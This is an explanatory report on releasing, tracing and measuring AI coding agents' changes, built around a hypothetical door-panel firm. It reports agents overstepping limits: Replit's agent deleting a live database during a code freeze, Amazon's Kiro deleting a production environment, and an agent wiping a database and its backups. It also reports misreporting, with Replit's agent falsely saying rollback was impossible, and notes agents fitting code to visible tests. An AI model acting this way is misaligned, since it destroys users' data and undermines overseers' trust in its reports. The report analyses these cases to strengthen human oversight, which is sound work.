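| Fault | What happens at 1% | What else helps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Crashes and failed requests | Usually show within minutes | |
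| Slowdowns | Show if they occur under light load | Load tests at full traffic, on the hardware in use |
| Silent data corruption | Every request appears to succeed | Regular checks that totals and records agree |
| Security holes | Nothing, until somebody attacks | Security review before the merge |
| Rare conditions | Show only if one of these users meets the condition | General rules tested on generated inputs |
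| Deleted data, sent emails, payments | The team may notice but can't undo them | Approval beforehand, backups, delayed deletion |

The door patch that ignores door 2 would go unnoticed even if it were released to one building at a time, because the panel wouldn't crash, slow down or log an error while it showed green with door 2 open. The firm could run the old and new versions side by side for a few weeks, with the old one controlling the light, and record every time their outputs differ. They would differ the first time door 2 was the only door open.

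A rollback also restores only the program, not its data. If the new version has saved records in a format the old one can't read, rolling back causes a new failure. Teams avoid this by splitting the change into two releases. The first writes both formats, and the second drops the old format once nobody expects to roll back.

### Microsoft: a fault that hid for over three months

In July 2026, Microsoft shipped a fix to the gateway servers that connect users to Microsoft 365. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the update passed its load tests and ran worldwide without trouble. But under heavy load, it made tasks inside Windows compete for the same lock until a server ran out of processing power and memory. The effect is worse on newer machines with more processor cores, and the load tests had focused on weaker machines.

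Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that coincided on November 12: reduced capacity during planned maintenance, a shift of Teams traffic onto the email gateways, and the North American peak. Microsoft considers this combination normal and says it would have caused no disruption without the fault. As servers stopped responding, their traffic moved to healthy ones, which then failed too. Constantin reports that over 80% of the servers were unresponsive at the worst point. According to the timeline in 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*, the disruption lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes.

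Microsoft has staged releases, feature flags and rollback, but none of them could quickly undo a change that was several months old, presumably because later updates had built on it. Engineers had to write a new update to restore the Windows code's earlier behaviour. Meanwhile, queued traffic overwhelmed servers as soon as they restarted.

Woodruff (2026) points out in *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* that Microsoft said AI agents had nothing to do with the outage. The outage is still a reason to be cautious about the low revert rates that Vercel, Meta and the Claude Code team report, because a fault like this wouldn't show up in those rates until months after the merge.

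### Agents that change live systems directly

Staged release covers only changes that go through the release process. An agent with access to a live system can do damage without opening a pull request.

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr.AI, was trying out Replit's coding agent when it deleted the project's live database. Tom's Hardware reports that the agent did this against explicit instructions and during a code freeze, when nothing was supposed to change. The freeze was evidently only an instruction, since the agent still had the access to delete live data.

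The agent then told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible, but Lemkin wrote in posts reproduced by LatestLY that the rollback did work. A team should therefore practise restoring its data before it needs to, and not rely on the agent to say whether a restore is possible.

Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He announced changes that included automatic separation of development and production databases, a better rollback system, and a planning-only mode (Fortune, 2025). The separation matters most because it puts a hard limit on what the agent can reach. Masad also promised to investigate what had happened, according to NDTV.

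Backups need the same separation. Woodruff briefly mentions a case from April 2026 in which an agent made a single call that deleted a startup's production database and every volume backup in nine seconds.

Amazon's cloud business, AWS, had a smaller incident in December 2025. The Financial Times' *Amazon holds engineering meeting following AI-related outages* describes how engineers let Amazon's coding agent Kiro change a tool that shows customers their costs. Kiro chose to "delete and recreate the environment", and the interruption lasted 13 hours. Amazon blames user error in the form of a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions), and says the same could have happened with any tool or by hand. It stresses that the disruption affected one service in one of AWS's 39 regions.

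Both accounts can be true, because the agent chose a destructive action and overly broad permissions allowed it. Amazon has since made peer review mandatory for production access. A senior AWS employee quoted by The Decoder described at least two such outages as "entirely foreseeable". Amazon says the claim that a second event affected AWS is entirely false.

### Amazon's shop outages of March 2026

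*Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amazon's retail website had four high-severity incidents in one week in early March. The Financial Times quoted a briefing note for engineers that listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" among the factors in a trend of incidents. Roytburg adds that someone deleted that reference before the meeting.

Amazon replied that none of the incidents involved AI-written code and only one involved AI tools. In that one, an engineer followed wrong advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. Amazon's reply conflicts with the note less than it seems to, because an engineer can make an AI-assisted change without using AI-written code, and because the note concerned a pattern going back to the third quarter of 2025, while the reply covers about a week.

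Internal documents, obtained by Business Insider and reported by NDTV, suggest that AI tools played a small part in Amazon's worst outages. On March 2, customers saw wrong delivery times at checkout, partly because of Amazon's AI assistant Q, and Amazon lost about 120,000 orders. On March 5, it lost 6.3 million orders, over 50 times as many, after someone deployed a production change without the formal documentation and approval process.

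Containment also failed in the incident involving the AI tool. Amazon says its systems let the engineer's error have a broader impact than it should have. The company has since updated its internal guidance.

Accounts conflict on whether Amazon also changed its approval rules. According to the Financial Times, the briefing note required junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for any AI-assisted change. *Proceed with caution* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Amazon denies having such a rule. NDTV describes a different measure, a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical systems. Under the reset, two people must review each change, engineers must use the documentation and approval tool, and reliability rules are enforced automatically.

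Amazon's denial concerns rules for engineers working with AI tools, so it doesn't rule out a temporary measure for all changes to critical systems. A rule based on which system a change affects is also easier to enforce, because the gate can detect that but not whether the change's author took advice from an AI. Either kind of rule would have helped on March 5 only if nobody could bypass it when deploying.

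### Surveys of AI-related outages

A survey found that 81% of engineering leaders had seen a production incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months. InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026) reports that Undo, which sells debugging software, paid for the survey and the research firm Coleman Parkes carried it out. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 300 senior leaders responded in July and August 2026, all at large US and UK companies that develop mission-critical software on complex codebases.

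The question was roughly whether the organisation had experienced any incident "linked to" its use of these tools. That is much weaker than asking whether AI-written code had caused one, and a single incident is enough for a yes. Large companies have many incidents, so most would say yes even if AI made no difference. Suppose each company has ten incidents in six months, and 15% of its changes involve AI but are no riskier than the rest:

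```
chance that at least one incident involves AI = 1 - 0.85^10 = 80%
```

The 81% figure therefore can't show whether AI-written changes fail more often. Managers in the same survey estimated that 35% of AI-generated code reaches production before engineers fully understand it. How much code ships this way is a more useful question, but few companies measure it.

Incident rates per change are better evidence. Woodruff cites data from the vendor Faros AI, in which production incidents per pull request rose by 242.7% on teams that used AI heavily. Larger pull requests would raise the figure even if each line of code were as reliable as before. Woodruff, who believes that unread AI code is a growing danger, concedes that nobody can point to one outage that such code caused. Hall (2026), in *AI code quality*, traces AWS's large outage in October 2025 to a timing fault in automated address management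 rather than AI-written code. But few companies publish enough detail to establish who or what wrote a faulty line, so the lack of a public case is weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

### Tracing a failure to its change

A company can answer that question for its own failures if it keeps the right record when each change merges. Much of this information is hard to reconstruct months later, after the agent's model and instructions have changed. For the door patch, the record might look like this:

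| Item | What to keep |
| --- | --- |
| Change | The pull request, the exact version merged, and the panel release that first included it |
| Agent | The product, model version and settings |
| Instructions | The task, any approved plan, the version of AGENTS.md, and other documents the agent opened |
| Checks | The tests that ran, the AI reviewer's findings, and the risk tier |
| Approvers | Who approved, and which version of the patch they read |

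The list of documents would matter in a case like Amazon's, where the wrong advice came from an old wiki page. Correcting only the code would leave the page there to mislead the next agent.

When a guard reports that the light is green with door 2 open, the firm can proceed as follows:

1. Return the panels to the previous version before looking for the cause, and save the logs.
2. Write a reproduction test, which here opens only door 2 and requires that the light is not green.
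3. Find the change that introduced the fault by *bisection*. This means running the test on a version halfway through the suspect changes, then repeating the search in whichever half contains the fault. A release with 100 changes takes at most seven runs, and even the 17,000 changes that Anthropic merges on a busy day would take about 15.
4. Look up that change's record and work out why each gate passed it. The agent's tests never opened door 2 alone, and the approvers may have read a summary that left this out.
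5. Repair the code until the test passes, then widen the test to cover all 32 doors.
6. Search for other changes that the same agent version made under the same instructions, and add the faulty patch to the set used for checking reviewers.

Bisection works only if the test fails reliably. A test for Microsoft's fault would have needed heavy traffic on many-core servers while part of the capacity was switched off. Once engineers know those conditions, they can reproduce them in a load test for every later gateway update.

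The approver's name is there so the team can ask what that person saw. If the summary showed that all tests passed and door 2 appeared nowhere on the screen, a better summary will probably prevent more faults than a reprimand. If the person approved the patch within seconds, the team should check how many other patches were waiting in the queue that day.

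## Choosing metrics and reading them

A team has to count outcomes over hundreds of changes to find out whether a review gate is too loose or too strict, because tracing a failure to the change that caused it explains only that failure. Every count the team can use is incomplete.

| Measure | What it shows | How it misleads | Pair it with |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Test pass rate | Share of patches that pass the tests | Weak tests pass wrong patches, and agents fit code to tests they can see | Hidden tests |
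| Similarity to a reference patch | How much of the text matches a known fix | One different character can be the bug | Tests of behaviour |
| Merge rate | Share of proposals accepted | Depends on the task, the project and how strict the gate is | Share read by a person; later fixes |
| Share merged without edits | How often the first version satisfied whoever merged it | Rises when reviewers stop reading | Follow-up fixes |
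| Review time | How long changes wait | Averages mix instant merges with real reviews | Share with a written human comment |
| Revert rate | Changes bad enough to undo | Misses faults that nobody notices or that people repair with a new patch | Random audits |
| Follow-up fixes | Repair work after the merge | Busy files attract unrelated fixes | A check that the fix repairs that change |
| Survival of lines | How long code stays unmodified | People edit good code to add features and leave unused bad code alone | The reason for each edit |
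| Escaped defects | Faults that passed every gate | Counts only known faults, so better monitoring raises it | Random audits; time since the merge |
| Incidents | Harm to users | Rare, unequal in severity and sometimes months late | Severity; number of changes |

### Similar text, different behaviour

Scores such as CodeBLEU compare generated code with a reference solution. They take little compute because the code doesn't have to run, but the door panel example shows why they are a poor test of correctness. In the code below, `shut` holds the 32 values, numbered from 0, and `ok` starts as the value for door 1.

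```
developers' fix:  for i in range(1, 32): ok = ok and shut[i]
wrong patch:      for i in range(2, 32): ok = ok and shut[i]
another fix:      ok = (shut.count(False) == 0)
```

The wrong patch differs from the developers' fix by one character and skips door 2. The correct patch shares almost no text with the developers' fix but gives the right answer on every input. A score based on matching text would rank the wrong patch far above it. A close match can also mean that the model memorised a published fix. Comparing text is more useful for spotting duplicate pull requests, which are a common reason for refusal.

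### What a merge rate measures

*On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined 567 pull requests that developers made with Claude Code between February and April 2025. Projects merged 83.8% of them, compared with 91.0% of pull requests that the same developers had written without the agent. Of the merged pull requests, 54.9% of the agent's and 58.5% of the human-written ones were merged without changes. Together, these rates mean that projects merged about 46% of all the agent's pull requests as submitted, and about 53% of the human-written ones. When pull requests were revised before merging, the most common purpose was to fix bugs (45.1%).

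Claude Code's merge rate is very different in other data. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests from 2025, in projects with over 100 stars (GitHub's bookmarks). *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?* (Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues, 2026) covers only closed pull requests in projects with at least 500 stars and excludes those where only bots had commented. The newest figures come from Amplifying's *Coding Agents*, which tracks agents on public GitHub.

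| Agent | Ehsani and colleagues | Peralta and colleagues | Amplifying |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI Codex | 82.6% | 71.0% | 87.1% |
| Cursor | 65.2% | 71.4% | 66.4% |
| Claude Code | 59.0% | 61.0% | 91.5% |
| Devin | 53.8% | 53.6% | 61.3% |
| GitHub Copilot | 43.0% | 58.7% | 80.5% |

Codex leads Cursor by 17 points in the first column and trails it slightly in the second. Some of the variation comes from which pull requests are counted. Ehsani and colleagues count pull requests that are still open as unmerged and get an overall merge rate of 71.5%. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) excludes open pull requests and gets 76.8%, apparently from the same 24,014 merges. Its rate for human pull requests is 82.8%.

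A high merge rate can also mean that nobody checked the work. Amplifying warns that, when there is little review, it means the agent merges its own work. In its sample from July and August 2026, Amplifying found no human reviewer on 54.5% of 268 merged agent pull requests in established projects. The software company Intercom reports in *AI is approving our pull requests* that over 19% of its pull requests are approved automatically without a human reviewer, so a merge there may mean only that one AI system approved another's work.

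The kind of task affects merge rates about as much as the agent does. Ehsani and colleagues report merge rates of 84% for documentation, 79% for changes to automated checks, 64% for bug fixes and 55% for performance work. A team can therefore raise its overall merge rate by giving its agent more documentation to write. *Comparing AI Coding Agents* (2026) found a gap of 29 points between task types in 7,156 pull requests, and no agent was best at every type. Claude Code ranked first for documentation in that study, at 92.3%, while Ehsani and colleagues put it at 75% for the same kind of work, but from only 32 pull requests.

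Rejections are also a poor measure of bad code. Ehsani and colleagues sampled 600 rejected pull requests and found that 38% received no meaningful human response before closure and 23% duplicated other work. Failed builds or tests accounted for 17%, and people had identified an incorrect or incomplete solution in only about 6%. Peralta and colleagues attributed 35.7% of 353 rejections to clear failures by the agent and 31.2% to workflow reasons, and found no visible reason for the rest.

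Whether a project merges a patch may depend more on the project's history with the agent than on the patch. In *Merged, Not Measured*, Qi, Li and colleagues (2026) studied 1,262 agent patches meant to make software faster. Acceptance rose from 31–37% to 70% as the agent built a track record in the project. Patches with tests or measurements were accepted no more often than those without.

An overall median can be similarly misleading for review times. Russo (2026), in *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters*, found that 57.7% of the agent pull requests that merged did so within six minutes of opening, while those that drew a review or comment took a median of 2.2 hours. The overall median would therefore be under six minutes, which does not show how long review takes. Differences between projects accounted for about two-fifths of the variation in how long agents' pull requests stayed open,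 so pooling projects can hide a serious delay in one of them.

### A company that doubled its merged pull requests

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, officially measured as merged pull requests per engineer per month. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 to 44.3 a month. The researchers attribute a factor of about 1.5 to developers' own use of AI. The rest of the increase affected all developers at the same time, so the researchers can't identify its cause from the data.

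According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The number of pull requests doesn't seem to have been inflated in the most obvious way, by splitting the same work into more of them, since the median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%.

The review gate changed instead. Pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. The share reviewed by AI rose from about 19% to 84%. Under these conditions, AI-authored pull requests merged at the same rate as others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. This is weak evidence of equal quality, because the merge rate can stay steady while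 patches get worse if review becomes more lenient.

Review time was also misleading. The 90th-percentile time to finish a merged pull request peaked near 66 hours in 2025, then fell because fewer pull requests received a written human comment. For those that did, it peaked near 114 hours and was still about 73 in 2026, compared with 63 before the rise.

Signals from after the merge are harder to distort this way, and they showed no sudden drop in quality. The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly across the company, as reverts per developer rose 1.4 times while all pull requests rose 1.8 times. These figures count reverts without tracing them to the changes they undid, so they can't show whether AI-authored changes needed undoing more often. The study also found that AI-authored pull requests were about six points less likely to be reverts. That figure measures how often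 AI-authored pull requests undo earlier changes, and it is easy to misread as how often AI-authored changes are undone.

To measure follow-up fixes, He and colleagues checked whether a pull request's author opened a bug fix in the same codebase within seven days. Such fixes were 5.3 percentage points more common after AI-authored pull requests. But new features were also 4.8 points more common, so these authors were simply busier. The estimated difference between the two effects was 0.3 points, which is indistinguishable from zero. The test is blunt because it counts 45.5% of pull requests as having a "follow-up fix", and it misses repairs by anyone else. The researchers acknowledge that both measures also miss problems that develop slowly, such as code becoming harder to maintain.

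Most of the measures in the table can be gamed as easily as the number of merged pull requests. A team under pressure to lower its revert rate can fix faults with new patches instead of reverting the change. People can shorten reviews by approving without reading, or reduce the incident count by classifying an outage as a "minor disruption". This can happen without anyone being dishonest. Keeping these numbers out of individual performance reviews helps, as does pairing each one with a measure that gets worse when people take the shortcut.

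### Reverts and fixes in open-source projects

Revert rates differ between agents. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) found that developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's commits and 1.6% of people's. For OpenHands, the rate was 34% higher than for people. Agents and people do different work, so these rates aren't a fair comparison of their skill.

*Who Finishes the Job?* (Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett, 2026) has the best data on follow-up fixes. Of 4,505 merged agent pull requests, 22.9% were followed within 30 days by another merged pull request that was labelled as a fix and edited at least one of the same files. A language model, checked against human judgments, was then used to identify which of these later pull requests repaired a fault that the earlier one had introduced. Only 4.5% of the agent pull requests had such a repair, so counting every later fix to the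 same file would overstate their rate about fivefold.

Over the same period, 3.7% of agents' merges and 2.3% of people's needed a verified fix. Within the same projects, the odds of needing a fix were 1.62 times as high for agents, with a 95% interval of 1.10 to 2.39. This study is stronger evidence than the company's data because it ties each fix to a particular change, but its pull requests date from the first seven months of 2025 or earlier. Half of the fixes arrived in the first week, so a seven-day count gives an early warning but misses about half of the fixes a 30-day count finds.

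In Ehsani and colleagues' data, Codex had the highest merge rate and Copilot the lowest, but 5.5% of Codex's merges later needed a verified fix, compared with 3.5% of Copilot's. The two agents work in different projects, so these figures can't be used to rank them. But a buyer who looked only at merge rates would have missed the difference in fixes.

### How long agents' code survives

Some critics suspect that developers soon have to rewrite the code that agents produce. Researchers test this by tracking each added line until someone changes or deletes it, and the results conflict.

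*Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?* (Xia and Miller, 2026) followed lines of code in 182 projects for about a year. Developers changed agents' lines about as often as people's, but corrective changes were 49% more frequent for agents' lines, though the 95% interval runs from 5% to 112%. Within 180 days, bug fixes had changed 4.0% of agents' lines and 2.7% of people's. The extra maintenance was about 6% greater for every additional 10 percentage points of pull requests that a project merged without review. This fits the idea that review catches faults, but projects that skip review probably differ in other ways too.

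In *Will It Survive?* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), agents' lines of code lasted longer than people's in the same projects when every pull request counted equally, but there was no significant difference when every line counted equally. The researchers explain why with a hypothetical project in which one pull request adds 10,000 lines that someone reformats a week later, and 99 others add ten lines each that nobody changes. The reformatting changes 91% of the added lines, but those lines come from only 1% of the pull requests.

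The same researchers then analysed their data in 88 ways for *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026). Code from agents that a developer supervises, mostly Copilot, generally lasted longer than people's code. For the more autonomous Devin, the result depended on the method. When the calculation treated every line as independent, 15 of the 22 analyses that compared code across projects found that developers modified Devin's code sooner than people's. That number fell to three, no more than chance would produce, once the calculation allowed for lines in the same project changing together. The reanalysis also found that the higher rate of corrective changes in Xia and Miller's design depends on how one classifies the reason for each edit.

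The evidence suggests that agents' code is not disposable. Within 14 days, developers in this dataset modified 8.3% of the lines written by supervised agents, 12.0% of those written by Devin and 9.6% of those written by people. Line survival is still a poor choice for a team's dashboard, because it takes a lot of work to measure and a long-lived line may be correct, unused, or wrong in a way that nobody has noticed.

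### How many changes a comparison needs

Reverts are rare, so small samples say little about them. Suppose a team wants to know whether a looser gate has doubled its revert rate. It accepts a 5% chance of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of detecting a real doubling. With *p1* as the old rate and *p2* as the new one, a standard approximation is:

```
changes per group = 7.85 x [p1(1 - p1) + p2(1 - p2)] / (p2 - p1)^2

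from 1.7% to 3.4%:  7.85 x (0.0167 + 0.0328) / 0.017^2 = about 1,345
from 0.4% to 0.8%:  7.85 x (0.0040 + 0.0079) / 0.004^2 = about 5,840
```

The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)<sup>2</sup>, where the two numbers follow from the chosen error rates. The starting rates of 1.7% overall and 0.4% for low-risk changes that a person had reviewed come from Vercel. Vercel's trial was much too small to detect a doubling from 0.4%.

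The door-panel firm merges about 90 changes a week without a person reading them. It would need 15 weeks to collect 1,345 of these changes and about 15 months to collect 5,840. It would also need a comparison group of the same size. If it has long records and can treat the old rate as known, about 570 or 2,470 new changes are enough, but it then can't separate the effect of the gate from the effect of anything else that changed at the same time, such as a new model.

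These figures also rest on the assumption that reverts are independent. One bad line in an instruction file could cause ten reverts in a week, and those ten are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten, so it helps to count causes as well as reverts.

### Why audits find faults that reverts miss

A revert requires someone to notice the fault, trace it to a change and decide that undoing the change is the best repair. Many wrong changes never get that far. In this invented example, the revert rate is a tenth of the true fault rate:

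```
merged changes                     1,000
wrong                                 20    (2.0%)
noticed within three months            8
repaired with a new patch              6
reverted                               2    (0.2%)
```

In an audit, the team draws a random sample of merged changes instead of starting from complaints. Someone who didn't write or approve the changes checks each one against its task, runs extra tests and tries difficult inputs. This can find faults that no one has reported.

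In *Merged, Not Measured*, researchers re-ran 30 merged patches that were supposed to make software faster. Eighteen achieved the claimed improvement, three fell short of it, and nine (30%) gave no significant gain or made the software slower. Fourteen changed the program's behaviour on inputs that the tests didn't cover. Developers are unlikely to revert a patch that fails to speed anything up, because nothing visibly breaks. The sample is small, so the true share of patches without a significant gain could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 48%. That range applies only to performance patches that changed a test, because the sample included no others.

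Suppose a team audits 300 merged changes at random and finds that six are wrong. The estimated error rate is 2%, with a 95% interval of about 0.9% to 4.3% (by Wilson's method, which works better than the usual formula for small percentages). This rules out a rate of 10%, but 1% and 4% are both still plausible. If the team had found no errors, the true rate would probably be below 1%. If it had audited only 30 changes and found no errors, the true rate could still be nearly 10%.

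The auditors' mistakes matter as much as the sample size. If they wrongly flag 1% of sound changes, about three of the six findings are false, so a failing test or a second opinion should confirm each finding. Auditors also miss faults, and a team can estimate how many by planting some. If the auditors catch 60% of the planted faults, a measured rate of 2% suggests a true rate of about 3.3%.

At half an hour each, 300 audits take 150 hours. The door-panel firm could do ten a week, which takes five hours and gives a first full result after 30 weeks. If it chooses to audit more changes from the riskier tiers, it should calculate the rate for each tier separately and weight the tiers by their share of all merges, or the overall rate will look too high.

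### A dashboard for the door-panel firm

The firm's dashboard can be short because it only needs numbers that could change a decision. Merge rate and number of merges are left out on purpose.

| Measure | How to count it | When to look |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wrong changes | Confirmed faults in ten random audits a week, with the 95% interval | Every quarter |
| Faults in tier 0 | Confirmed faults among the one in ten that a person reads | Every week, over the last 50 |
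| Reverts and verified fixes | Those within 30 days of the merge, by tier and by cause | Every month |
| Escaped defects and incidents | Severity, days since the merge, and which checks the change passed | At once |
| Reading | Share of tier 1 and 2 changes with a written human comment, and the slowest tenth of waits | Every month |
| Reviewers' catch rate | Planted faults found, out of those planted | Every quarter |

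Definitions need to stay fixed, because a change in what is counted can change the numbers even when review practice stays the same. Bodkin and colleagues offer a usable definition, which counts a pull request as human-reviewed if a person other than the author reviewed it within eight weeks of its creation. In their data, 66.5% of merged AI-assisted pull requests met that definition in November 2025 and 78.6% did in December. A jump that large in a month more likely reflects a different mix of pull requests than a sudden change in reviewers' habits, so one unusual month is a reason to investigate before changing a review gate.

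The firm should write its rules before it sees the results. These would suit its size:

1. **Tighten at once after serious harm.** If a fault unlocks a door, takes a wrong payment or exposes customer data, that kind of change moves up a tier the same day. The investigation comes afterwards.
2. **Tighten after two confirmed faults in the last 50 tier 0 reviews.** If only 1% of these changes were wrong, this would happen by chance about 9% of the time. If 5% were wrong, it would happen 72% of the time. A false alarm costs only some extra reading, so the rule can afford to be sensitive.
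3. **Reduce the load if reviewers catch fewer than half of the planted faults.** Adding a second approver who doesn't read the patch either would not help. Smaller patches and a change of reviewers might.
4. **Loosen one kind of change at a time, after 150 clean reviews.** If reviewers found nothing wrong in 150 tier 1 changes of the same kind, the true fault rate is probably below 2%, or 3.3% if they catch only 60% of faults. There should also have been no serious escaped defect of that kind for six months, since Microsoft's gateway fault stayed hidden for more than three.
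5. **Never loosen a gate because the queue is long.** If the queue keeps growing and no kind of change qualifies under the fourth rule, the firm should give its agents fewer tasks.
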